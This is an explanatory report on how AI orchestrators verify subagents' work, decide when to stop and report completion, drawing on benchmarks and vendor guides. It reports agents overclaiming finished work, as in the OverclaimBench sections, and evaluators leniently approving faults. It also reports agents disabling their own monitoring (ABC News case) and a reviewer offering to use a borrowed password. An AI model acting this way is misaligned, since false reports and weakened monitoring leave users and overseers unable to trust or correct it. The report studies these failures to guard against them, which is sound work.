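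A checking program gives the same verdict every time, but agents often write these programs too. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well they do this, using 222 tasks and 4,993 hidden cases that include correct solutions, valid alternatives, ordinary errors and attempts to cheat the check. One agent's program rejected a permitted read-only query because the agent had left the query tool off the list of allowed tools. Sometimes the agents had tested their programs only on solutions that met their own unnecessary requirements, or had never confirmed that any valid solution would pass. An orchestrator's prompt could guard against this by requiring each new checking program to accept one clearly correct solution and reject one clearly wrong one.

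Asking for more tests is less useful. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, breaks code to check whether an agent's tests detect the faults. Better models wrote fewer tests, each aimed at a specific gap.

### Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator

In 2026, an engineer at Anthropic described a system that separates doing the work from judging it. When agents evaluated their own work, they tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The problem was worst in visual design, where no test can determine whether a page looks good.

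The engineer began with two agents, a generator that designed web pages and an evaluator that graded them. Both received four criteria: coherent design, originality, sound technical execution and usability. The evaluator also received examples with detailed scores. It opened each page in a browser, graded it and wrote a critique, and the generator revised the page or started again. They repeated this for 5 to 15 rounds.

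Even before the evaluator gave feedback, the first drafts were better than pages made without any criteria, so some of the benefit came from telling the generator what good work looked like. As a side effect of the wording, a line about the best designs being "museum quality" pushed the pages toward a similar look.

For complete applications, the engineer added a planner, and the work went as follows:

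1. The planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It left out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake there could spread through the rest of the build.
2. The generator took one feature at a time and proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. The result, called a sprint contract, defined "done" before the generator wrote any code.
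3. The generator built the feature and assessed its own work.
4. The evaluator operated the running application through Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser. It clicked through the interface as a user would, and it also tested the database and the connections between parts of the program.
5. The evaluator graded product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each had a hard threshold. If any grade fell below its threshold, the feature failed and the generator received a list of faults.

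Contracts could be very specific, and one for a game's level editor had 27 criteria. With hard thresholds, an attractive design could not make up for a broken feature the way it could have if the scores had been averaged.

The evaluator was still lenient at first. In early runs it found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The engineer read its logs, looked for judgments that a person would dispute, and rewrote its prompt to address them. After several rounds the grading was reasonable, though the evaluator still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features. Even so, the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator skeptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

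The engineer compared the system with a single agent by asking each to write a program for making retro video games, with both running on Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game, although a wall too high to jump over blocked part of a level. The three-agent run cost more than 20 times as much.

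This comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed. The planner had expanded the request to 16 features, so the two systems were building different products, and one had a far larger budget. The evidence also comes from a few runs, judged by the person who designed the system.

With the more capable Opus 4.6, the engineer removed components one at a time and eventually moved the evaluator to the end of the build. One run produced a music program in about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. But Claude can't hear, so the evaluator had little basis for judging the music. The engineer concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost on tasks the model can't do reliably alone, and is unnecessary overhead on the rest.

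### The arithmetic of a checker

Three numbers determine how much bad work gets past a checker: the share of outputs that are wrong (b), the share of wrong outputs that the checker catches (d), and the share of good outputs that it rejects by mistake (f). Among the outputs it accepts:

**share wrong = b(1 − d) ÷ [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]**

Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are wrong, and the checker rejects 70% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the good ones. It rejects 14 wrong outputs and 4 good ones, and accepts 6 wrong outputs and 76 good ones. About 7% of the 82 outputs it accepts are wrong.

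| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Share of accepted work that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 20% |
| Catches 70%, rejects 5% of good work | 6 | 4 | 7% |
| Stricter: catches 90%, rejects 20% of good work | 2 | 16 | 3% |
| Two independent checkers like the one in the second row | 1.8 | 7.8 | 2% |
| Like the one in the second row, but blind to half of the worker's errors | 13 | 4 | 15% |

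The stricter checker lets less bad work through, but almost half of the outputs it rejects are good. This tradeoff is probably worthwhile if a rejection only leads to one more look at a file. But if a rejection sends a subagent to repair code that already works, the repair could introduce a new fault.

An instruction's wording can change which of these rows a checker falls in. In its guide to prompting Claude Opus 5, Anthropic warns that a code reviewer told to "be conservative" or to report only severe problems may follow the instruction literally and report less. It recommends asking the reviewer for every problem and filtering the list in a separate pass. This keeps d high in the first pass and lowers f in the second.

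In the last row of the table, the worker and the checker share blind spots, and both would make the mistakes behind 10 of the 20 wrong outputs. The checker catches none of those and 70% of the other 10, so 13 wrong outputs get through. A second checker with exactly the same blind spots would catch few of those 13, however many times it looked.

In the twelve-file review, the user asked the agents to ignore the old export code. Suppose the live payment service still calls one of the old export files. A reviewer might skip that file, and an orchestrator running on the same model might accept the omission. A program that lists every file the payment service calls would reveal the omission.

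Evidence suggests that models do share such blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favor solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that training models to reason can strengthen this bias. Models gained little from checking their own solutions on any type of task. A checker from a different model family often helped more than the same model or another from its family. A developer who can run only one check may therefore gain more by changing the checker's model than by rewriting its prompt.

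### How well agents check their own work

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured these rates for ten models working through a command line. Each model attempted the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times. In every run, judge models identified the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then rebuilt the files as they stood at that moment and ran the benchmark's official tests on them, so that they could compare the agent's verdict with the test results.

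The agents rarely needed to be told to check their work. They checked it in 99.5% of runs that reached a complete solution, though they all used the same harness, which may have encouraged checking. In one example, an agent writes a script that waits for a database to start. The agent then tests the script with an address that includes a port number, finds that the script treats the address as the database's name, and fixes the error.

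Many checks were less successful:

| Measure | Average across ten models |
|---|---|
| Wrong solutions that the check caught | 61.4% |
| Right solutions that the check passed | 90.3% |
| Reported errors that were real | 92.7% |
| Passed solutions that were right | 51.5% |
| Caught errors that the agent then repaired | 49.4% |

When a check reported an error, there nearly always was one, but only about half of the solutions that passed were right, even though the agents weren't passing everything. The formula attributes most of this to how few solutions were right to begin with. The averages imply that only about 31% of the first complete solutions were right. If 80% had been right, about 90% of those passed by the same checks would have been correct. A pass from a subagent is therefore much weaker evidence on a difficult task than on an easy one.

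Fixing errors is a separate problem from detecting them. Multiplying the average detection and repair rates suggests that agents both caught and fixed only about 30% of their wrong first solutions. The repair rate ranged from 24% to 76% between models and had a 0.98 correlation with final accuracy. When an orchestrator detects a subagent's error, it might do better to have a stronger model fix it than to ask the subagent to look again.

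Luo and colleagues also tried to train better checking. They had a smaller model produce a complete solution, then had a stronger model, GLM-5.2, take over and instructed it to verify the solution, repair any defect and check again. They kept the successful runs, deleted the instruction from the records, and trained the smaller model on the stronger model's part. Success rates on Terminal-Bench rose by 10 to 17 percentage points for three Qwen models. Part of the gain came from better first solutions, but the result still suggests that a weak model may lack the skill of knowing what to check, whatever instructions it is given.

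The agents in this study checked their own solutions. An orchestrator judging a subagent's report has different evidence, so it could do better or worse. Luo and colleagues cite *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) among the work suggesting that agent-written tests often provide weak evidence, which would be a problem for both self-checking agents and orchestrators.

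### Asking for more certainty

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) is the most direct test of verification wording. Weinberger and Hozez gave agents 24 coding tasks with hidden tests and varied only the user's instructions, one version of which demanded unusually strong certainty. They registered their hypotheses and thresholds in advance, and the judge that labeled the agents' reasoning didn't know which prompt each agent had received.

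The demand for certainty made all six open models recheck facts they had already settled. They wrote 1.3 to 1.9 times as much reasoning and typically made about two more tool calls after their solution already worked. In the most extreme case, an agent reran a passing test suite six times. None of this raised the success rate. Restating the task also made the prompt longer but had almost no effect on how much work the models did, so the extra work came from the demand for certainty rather than the prompt's length.

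Across all the prompts, runs with the most redundant checking cost 18 times as much as runs with none. Most runs with a sentence about certainty in the prompt had much less redundancy than that, so the 18-fold difference doesn't measure the effect of adding such a sentence.

More checking also had little room to help. Agents with the ordinary prompt already succeeded 96.5% of the time in a related comparison on the same benchmark. Extra checks could catch more errors on harder tasks, where more first attempts fail.

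Weinberger and Hozez report a contrary result. On a task with an ambiguous description, they told agents to make the smallest sufficient change and then stop. Three of five runs failed the hidden tests, compared with none of five with the ordinary prompt. The agents had not opened a project file that spelled out the requirements. Five runs is a small sample, but the failure is easy to understand, because a model that avoids rerunning tests unnecessarily can still need to look for evidence it hasn't seen. Telling the agents to read the requirements file before accepting the work would have addressed the fault, but telling them to be certain might not have.

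The harness also affects how much the models check their work. In Claude Code, about half of all tool calls ran tests, compared with 22% in another harness, PI.DEV. Success rates were similar. A developer may therefore be adding a verification instruction to a system that already checks a great deal.

### Opposing advice about Claude Opus 5

Anthropic advises developers to delete verification instructions, such as "use a subagent to verify" and "double-check your answer," from prompts for Opus 5. The company says the model checks its own work without being asked, so these instructions lead to redundant checking, and removing them saves tokens "with no loss in quality." Its guide gives no figures for this.

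Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes the same tendency. Pre-release users reported that the model kept rechecking answers it had already verified. In one experiment, models had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early version of Opus 5 failed in both of its runs. In one, it gave up on avoiding the second target and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and was silent for the last eight hours. Anthropic attributes the failures to the model repeatedly checking its own work, though three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 5* that better instructions could compensate for the problem, and that no competent user would have let the model sit idle for eight hours.

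Yet the system card also contains a warning about too little verification. Anthropic had Mythos 5 check a draft of the card's alignment section against internal records, and the review criticized the draft for omitting how Opus 5 behaves when it orchestrates other agents. Internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass subagents' claims on to users without verifying them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to study settings with several agents. It did not publish how often Opus 5 passes on unverified claims.

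The two findings are compatible if Opus 5 treats its own work and a subagent's report differently. When it writes code itself, it has the code available and can easily run another test. When a subagent reports that the code works, the orchestrator has only that report, with no record of the commands the subagent ran. To check the report, it would have to open files or repeat work that it delegated to avoid doing. A model could easily check its own work too much and its subagents' reports too little.

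Anthropic's wording partly supports this reading. Its sample instruction forbids using subagents to double-check "your own work", and in the same guide Anthropic praises Opus 5 for coordinating writers and verifiers effectively. But the lines it tells developers to remove include one asking for a final verification step on any non-trivial task, which could cover subagents' work too. A developer who deleted every sentence containing the word "verify" might also delete the only rule that makes the orchestrator look up a cited line.

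Overconfidence is another possible explanation. The same review found that the draft had understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. The model may relay a subagent's claims too readily because it asserts things too readily in general, whether the work is its own or a subagent's.

Anthropic gives different advice for other models. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends explicitly telling the model to check its work against the specification at regular intervals during long runs, and reports that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to do better than self-critique. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests a prompt that lets the model verify its work by any method and limits only the tests it permanently adds to a project. *Prompting best practices* still advises asking models to check their answers against stated criteria before they finish, and names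 Opus 5 as the exception. OpenAI likewise tells developers using GPT‑5.5 for coding to be explicit about tests and acceptance criteria.

Another instruction in the Fable 5 guide tells the model to check each claim about its progress against a tool result. This check could miss the fault that the reviewer described. A subagent's report often reaches the orchestrator as a tool result, so a false claim in the report would seem to have evidence behind it. An orchestrator needs a rule that separates a subagent's claims from evidence, such as "A subagent's report is a claim. Before you repeat it to the user, open the file or test output it relies on, or say that you haven't checked it."

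None of these sources tests such a rule on Opus 5. An experiment could plant false statements in subagents' reports and run the orchestrator with no verification instruction, with a general one, and with one that applies only to reports. It could then count how many false statements reach the user and how often the orchestrator repeats checks of its own work. This would show whether the narrow instruction can reduce the false statements without increasing the repeated checks.

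## What makes an orchestrator stop too early or too late?

An orchestrator stops too early if it ends a run before finishing the requested work, and too late if it keeps working after meeting the goal. In the twelve-file review, it would stop too early if it wrote its report with verdicts for only nine files, and too late if it started another round of reviewers after collecting all twelve verdicts and opening every cited line.

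A run can also end with work undone because it reached a limit on time, tokens or actions. An instruction to persist might help an agent that chose to stop, but not one that was cut off while still working.

### How unfinished runs end

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long command-line tasks, such as reproducing a research result or repairing a data-processing program. Each run had a 90-minute limit. A program scored the parts of each task, giving each run a score from 0 to 1, and runs that scored at least 0.95 counted as successes. Only 50 of 782 runs succeeded.

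The paper classifies how 660 of the failed runs ended. In 518 (78%), the agent was still working when time ran out. Most of these runs were far from complete, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In another 124 (19%), the agent chose to stop, and the rest ended in software errors.

Fourteen of the 124 chosen stops came at a score of 0.75 or more, and the paper calls these "false finishes". Half of them were on one task, where seven models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. The task probably has a requirement that is easy to miss. The agents couldn't see the final tests, and the visible ones covered mainly file formats and simple examples, so an agent that had passed every visible test had some reason to stop.

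In other runs, the agent chose to stop much earlier. Kimi K2.6 had an average score of only 0.11 when it stopped, compared with 0.51 for Kimi K2.7 Code. A final check might help an agent complete a nearly finished run, but it would do little for one that stops near the start.

Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney (2026) found in *BABA-Bench* that most incomplete runs ended because the agent chose to stop. Their benchmark simulates 47 real cases in which an advocate helps a patient get care, for example by finding out which insurer pays for a walker and then ordering it. The agent can take up to 150 actions and closes the case by calling a tool named "finish". Of 1,974 runs by 14 models, 1,053 left required work undone. The agent called "finish" in 744 of these (71%) and reached the action limit in 219 (21%).

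The difference between the benchmarks partly reflects their limits on time and actions. Runs on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench averaged 89 minutes, almost the full allowance, and many agents therefore had no chance to stop too early. On BABA-Bench, which allows 150 actions, 13 of the 14 models averaged fewer than 100 steps. All 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before the action limit, so a higher limit would probably not have helped it. It might have helped Inkling, which reached the limit in 54% of its runs.

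In BABA-Bench, agents clearly claimed completion in 717 final summaries, but 233 (32%) of those runs were incomplete. Those 233 were about a fifth of all incomplete runs, so in most incomplete runs the agent did not clearly claim to have finished.

Some agents may have stopped because they couldn't find a next step. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a route known to work, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The agents could see from the route both how to proceed and what remained, so the experiment can't separate the two benefits. A prompt that only instructs an agent to keep going would provide neither kind of information.

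### Carrying on after the goal is met

*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured late stopping with agents that move through simulated houses and do jobs such as switching on a lamp. The agent sees one image at a time and gets no message confirming that an action worked. It has to end each attempt with a report, much as CAMEL's trader had to send an end-of-task marker. The paper scored reaching the goal separately from reporting it correctly.

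Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B each reached the goal in about 40% of 1,000 attempts. Doubao also reported this correctly in 37% of attempts, but InternVL did so in only 17%. In 201 of the 399 attempts where InternVL reached the goal, it never sent a report and used up its remaining steps, mostly by moving around the house.

Agents that reported correctly usually did so within two steps of reaching the goal. The others usually failed by never reporting or by reporting something false, and rarely by reporting late.

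Other models usually reported too soon. Claude Sonnet 4 sent a false report in 69.9% of attempts. Chen and colleagues then repeated the test, but told agents after each action whether their path was blocked or an object was out of reach. Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but the share of attempts that ended with no report rose by 8.5 points, and its success rate rose by only 0.9 points. Counting only false reports would therefore make the feedback look much more helpful than it was.

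An orchestrator normally has better evidence than these agents, since it can run a test or open a file to check whether its work succeeded. Even so, the experiment suggests that rewording a prompt may have limited effect on stopping, because the main patterns stayed the same in the open models that the researchers retested with different prompts.

For a coding agent, stopping too late often means running more tests than the change needs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra may do this on small changes. It suggests telling the model to complete the required checks, then broaden or repeat them only if a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies it. An orchestrator's prompt could apply the same condition to starting another round of subagents.

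### Wrapping up near the context limit

Claude Sonnet 4.5 can track how much of its context window remains, and it sometimes started wrapping up unfinished work as the window filled. Anthropic's engineers call this "context anxiety". In a 2025 prompting guide, Anthropic suggested telling the model that the harness would compact its context automatically, so it should save its progress and keep working rather than stop early to conserve tokens.

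The instruction is safe only if the harness compacts the conversation. If it doesn't, an orchestrator that follows the instruction could fill its context window in the middle of an edit.

Compaction alone wasn't enough to keep Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up long coding projects too early. Anthropic explains that compaction leaves the same agent working from a shortened history, so the problem can persist. Its engineers therefore used context resets, in which the harness clears the context window and starts a fresh agent with a written handoff. Resets use more tokens and take longer.

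*Scaling Managed Agents*, from Anthropic, reports that when the engineers ran the same harness with Opus 4.5, the model no longer wrapped up early and the resets had become "dead weight". But Anthropic's general guide still includes the 2025 instruction and lists the newer Sonnet 5 among the models that track their remaining context. A developer can test whether a particular model needs the instruction by removing it and counting how many long runs end with work unfinished.

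### Announcing the next step instead of taking it

Claude Fable 5.1 also sometimes stops early on long tasks, ending its turn by describing what it will do next or by asking permission for a step the user has already requested. Nothing more happens until the user replies. An orchestrator that wrote "Next, I'll send file 12 back to the reviewer" at 6 p.m. might sit idle until the user returned the next morning.

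Anthropic suggests two additions to the system prompt for this problem. The main instructions in the first are below, with some ways they could go wrong.

| Instruction | Error it addresses | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| The user isn't watching and can't answer questions during the task. | Asking permission for work the user has requested | The statement is false if the user is present. |
| Proceed with reversible actions. Stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. | Pausing before routine steps | The model may misjudge what is reversible. |
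| If the user is asking a question or describing a problem, report your findings and stop. | Continuing from a diagnosis to an unrequested repair | The model may mistake a request for a question. |
| Check your last paragraph. If it is a plan, an analysis, a question or a promise, do that work now. | Announcing a step without taking it | An analysis may be exactly what the user wanted. |
| Stop only when the task is complete or you need input that only the user can provide. | Giving up partway | The rule doesn't say what to do when the budget is nearly gone. |

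Anthropic says the opening sentence about the user accounts for much of the effect and advises developers to keep it as written. The sentence may work because it gives the model a reason not to ask questions, which is that asking will hold up the work. Anthropic recommends the text for complex, unsupervised tasks and notes that stopping for a reply suits pair programming, where a person works alongside the model.

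The check on the last paragraph is easy to follow because the model only has to spot an unfulfilled "I'll" in text it has just written, without assessing the whole task. In the twelve-file review, however, the final paragraph should be an analysis, since the user asked for faults and not repairs. A developer could add: "In a review, the report of findings is the finished work. Do not go on to fix the faults."

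Anthropic acknowledges that the first addition can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests. Suppose the user who requested the twelve-file review writes "Check everything that handles refunds too." The orchestrator could take this to mean the refund function in file 8 or a separate refund service with 30 files. If it guesses wrong, it might finish the wrong review without asking. Anthropic advises developers to check this trade-off on their own tasks but publishes no figures for it.

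The second addition partly counteracts the side effect. It tells the model to make routine judgments itself but to check in when different readings would lead to materially different work. If a question arises partway through, the model should first do everything that doesn't depend on the answer. If one part is blocked, it should finish the rest and state what it left out and why.

Anthropic says a developer who needs a shorter prompt can use only the first addition and keep most of the effect. That would remove the instruction to check in when a request has materially different readings, so it's a poor choice for an orchestrator whose users often write vague requests.

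### OpenAI's instructions for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra, which is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. It may therefore stop where a user expects it to make a reasonable assumption. OpenAI suggests telling the model to infer the scope of the task from the conversation and keep working until it achieves the user's goal, unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible.

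A further instruction delays the request for approval until the model has completed all the work the user has already authorized, so that the user has a concrete result to approve. A coding agent, for example, would write and test a change before asking to release it. Some work is wasted if the user refuses, but after approval only the release remains.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's texts both favor doing reversible work before asking about it. OpenAI's doesn't say the user is absent, so it would remain accurate in a product where users come and go. But it also tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or approval steps because of "hypothetical risk". An orchestrator could read this as a reason to omit a useful warning, such as a reviewer's concern that replacing a payment key might interrupt service. A developer who uses this text should list the warnings the orchestrator must still pass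 on.

OpenAI also says that Astra can pause early when a skill file, which holds instructions for a particular kind of work, contains unclear or conflicting guidance. More persistence wouldn't fix this. OpenAI suggests having the model name the file and quote the instruction that led it to stop, so the developer can correct that instruction instead of adding another one to override it.

### The feature-list method

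An agent that joins a project partway through can mistake partial progress for a finished job. In Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025), engineers asked Opus 4.5 to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many sessions, each with a fresh context window. In early sessions, the model often tried to build the whole application at once and ran out of context with a feature half written. Later, the model would start a new session, see that some features worked, and declare the job done.

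The engineers dealt with both failures by changing the work's starting point:

1. An initializer agent expanded the user's request into a file of more than 200 features.
2. It marked every feature as failing.
3. It also created a startup script and a progress log, and saved a first version of the project.
4. In each later session, a coding agent made incremental progress and left a record for the next one.

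Each entry in the list has a category, a description, test steps and a field that records whether the feature passes. For the "new chat" button, for example, the steps are to click the button, confirm that a new conversation opens, and check that it appears in the sidebar. According to Seven Mental, a Chinese-language summary of the method, coding agents may change only the pass/fail field. Otherwise, an agent could finish the list by deleting the difficult entries.

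This gives a new session a better basis for stopping than its impression of the project. When 150 of 200 features pass, 50 remain, even if the website looks finished. BABA-Bench agents had no such list because the harness withheld the required outcomes from them. Anthropic does not report how much the list reduced early stopping, and its engineers introduced it together with the progress log and other changes.

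An orchestrator can do the same for the twelve-file review by creating a table that marks every file "unreviewed" before it starts any reviewers. The list must cover the user's whole request, though. If the initializer omits a feature, later agents can complete every entry and still stop too early. A coding agent can also mark a feature as passing without testing it properly, so the list doesn't replace verification.

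### Letting another model decide

Claude Code's /goal command lets a separate model decide when the working agent should stop. The user sets a condition, such as all the tests in a folder passing. Anthropic explains that after each turn, a small, fast model reads the condition and the conversation and returns one of three verdicts. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason for the verdict given to the agent as guidance. "Met" and "impossible" end the loop. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* says this means the working model doesn't have to decide what counts as "good enough".

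The evaluator can't run commands or open files, so it relies on what appears in the conversation. If an orchestrator repeats a subagent's claim that the tests pass, the evaluator may accept it. Anthropic advises users to state how Claude should prove the result, for example by running a particular test command and showing that it succeeds.

If a subagent is still running when the orchestrator's turn ends, Claude Code postpones the evaluation so that the evaluator doesn't judge an incomplete set of reports. Once the work has delayed the goal for 30 minutes, a check-in is due, and the harness prompts Claude to read the subagents' output and fix or stop any that are stuck.

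Claude Code also guards against endless loops by returning control to the user if Claude answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool. Users can add a limit to the condition, such as "or stop after 20 turns". But if the evaluator judges this condition met at turn 20, the goal is recorded as achieved, even if half the tests still fail. A separate outcome for reaching the limit would avoid this confusion.

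### A stop rule with four outcomes

The sample prompt for the twelve-file review tells the orchestrator to stop when every file has a verdict or after one repeat round, and to list the rest as unreviewed. A user who reads "unreviewed" can't tell whether to grant access, allow more time or investigate a danger. A fuller rule could require the orchestrator to end with one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | When it applies | What the orchestrator does |
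|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every file has a verdict, and the orchestrator has opened every cited line. | Send the report. Do not start another round. |
| Blocked | Every remaining file needs something that only a person can provide. | Finish all other work first. Name what is missing and who can provide it. |
| Out of budget | The run has reached 50 of its 60 minutes, or every remaining file has had its one repeat round. | Start no more reviewers. Report what is finished, what is not, and the next step. |
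| Unsafe to continue | The next step could cause harm that the user hasn't accepted, or would bypass a safeguard. | Stop at once and tell the subagents to stop. Do not look for another way to take the step. |

If more than one outcome applies, "unsafe to continue" takes priority, followed by "out of budget". The ten reserved minutes give the orchestrator time to write its report before the harness ends the run. A model can't reliably estimate how much time has passed, so the harness should supply the time with each subagent's report. A visible budget might lead some models to stop early, as Sonnet 4.5 did near its context limit, so developers should test for this too.

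Suppose that after 40 minutes, ten files have verdicts. The reviewer for the last group received an "access denied" message when it tried to open file 11, and it left out file 12 without explanation. The orchestrator shouldn't stop yet, because it can still get file 12 reviewed. It sends that file back and receives a verdict six minutes later. Only file 11 remains, so the outcome is "blocked", and the final report could begin:

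> The review is blocked because the repository denied access to file 11. The other eleven files have verdicts. The repository's owner can grant access. The next step is to review file 11 and check whether it affects the findings for file 12.

If file 12 still had no verdict after 50 minutes, the outcome would be "out of budget". The report would list both files but give different reasons, because more time would help with file 12 but not file 11.

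Suppose the reviewer finds another employee's password in a settings file and offers to use it to open file 11. An orchestrator with strong persistence instructions might accept, because Anthropic's text tells the model to gather missing information itself and reading a file is reversible. Persistence can go too far. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested over-persistence as one possible explanation.

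Under the four-outcome rule, using the password would bypass a safeguard, so the orchestrator would reject the offer, stop the run and report that the password is exposed. The harness should also deny the reviewer any access that depends on a borrowed password, because the orchestrator might not recognize the offer as unsafe.

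## Can an orchestrator's report of finished work be trusted?

A user who hands over a long task often sees only the final report. In the twelve-file review, the orchestrator could write "All twelve files reviewed" when no agent had opened file 12, and the user would have no reason to check. This is an overclaim, a report of work that the agents did not do, according to the record of the run. The orchestrator may have information showing that the claim is false, or it may be repeating what a subagent reported.

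### How OverclaimBench checks a report

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared agents' reports with their transcripts. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five tasks:

| Task | Files to review |
|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 |
| Security review of infrastructure settings | 100 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 |
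| Sign-off on a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 |
| Sprint plan based on a software team's backlog | 519 |

Each prompt requires a one-page brief and an account of how the agent scoped its review. Each task's files fit inside the context window of all eight commercial models, so those models didn't have to skip any for lack of space. The commercial models ran in their makers' own tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, while four open models ran in Claude Code. Every model attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs.

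A program determined which files the agents had read, using a lenient test. It counted a file as "touched" if a tool call's output contained at least one line found only in that file. A search that returned one such line from a 400-line file was enough, and a subagent's reading counted the same as the main agent's.

If a run had touched every file, the program labeled it complete. Otherwise a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of untouched files. It labeled the run "admission" if the agent disclosed the gap, "explicit overclaim" if the agent claimed to have fully read files it had not touched, and "omission" if the agent did neither. Smyth and colleagues count omissions and explicit overclaims as misleading.

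The program had already established what the agent had done, so the judge didn't have to work that out. The judge labeled each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times and gave 91.1% of them the same label every time. Most of the disagreements were between omission and explicit overclaim, which both count as misleading. This measures the judge's consistency and not its accuracy, because a judge can repeat the same mistake eight times.

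### Misleading reports were common

| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every file touched | 366 | 32.1% | |
| Admission | 152 | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Omission | 213 | 18.7% | 27.5% |
| Explicit overclaim | 409 | 35.9% | 52.8% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and they misled the user in 80.4% of those incomplete runs. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When Opus 5 misled the user, it always made an explicit false claim. Grok 4.6 more often didn't mention the untouched files.

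In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. GPT-5.6 Terra misled the user with a true statement. It wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had not opened 85 of them. By contrast, Opus 5 reported in one run that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named the largest group it had not read.

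Omissions count as misleading because the prompt asked how the agent had scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention the gap did not fully answer. This might seem harsh, since an agent can reasonably review a large project by searching for risky code instead of reading every file. If only explicit false claims count, the figure is 52.8% of incomplete runs.

The lenient test also misses some shallow reviews. An agent that saw one line of each file and claimed to have read every file in full would not count as overclaiming. Among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines.

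To see whether the gaps mattered, the researchers planted one to four defects in each set of files. Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of those runs were on the proof task, where the defects were hard to find. A user who gets an honest report at least knows that defects could remain, even if the review was poor.

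### Requiring or prohibiting subagents

In the main test, agents could choose whether to delegate. Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of its 100 runs and Claude Fable 5 in 44, while Opus 5 and the GPT models never did. The test used Claude Code 2.1.219, the version with the reported built-in rule against unrequested subagents. Among the incomplete reviews by Sonnet and Fable, 56% of those done with subagents contained an explicit overclaim, compared with 74% of those done without. However, the models delegated more on some tasks than on others, so the tasks might explain the difference.

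Smyth and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. Each model did each of the five tasks 20 times with subagents required and 20 times with subagents prohibited, for 1,200 runs. The prompts were identical except for one instruction, which every agent followed. One version told the agent to "use subagents to carry out substantive portions of the work" and to synthesize the findings itself, while the other told it to do all the work itself.

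| Measure | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average per run | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average per run | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports, share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Subagents made the reviews more thorough, and the share of all runs that misled the user fell by about a third. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, a larger share were misleading. The published percentages imply the following numbers of incomplete reviews for each family:

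| Models and condition | Admission | Omission | Explicit overclaim | Share misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, prohibited | 56 | 0 | 103 | 65% |
| Claude, required | 10 | 18 | 57 | 88% |
| GPT, prohibited | 10 | 69 | 104 | 95% |
| GPT, required | 2 | 67 | 41 | 98% |

The increase for Claude was statistically significant. GPT's share was already close to 100% and did not change significantly. Explicit overclaims were about equally common among Claude's incomplete reviews in both conditions (65% and 67%), so nearly all of the increase came from omissions. Sonnet 5 accounted for 14 of the 18.

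The comparison can't establish that delegation makes Claude less honest, because requiring subagents also changed which reviews were incomplete. Claude had 159 incomplete reviews without subagents and 85 with them. If subagents had completed 46 of the reviews that would have ended in an admission and 28 that would have ended in a misleading report, 10 admissions and 75 misleading reports would remain. Those are the observed numbers, so the same result could have occurred even if no agent had changed how it reported a gap.

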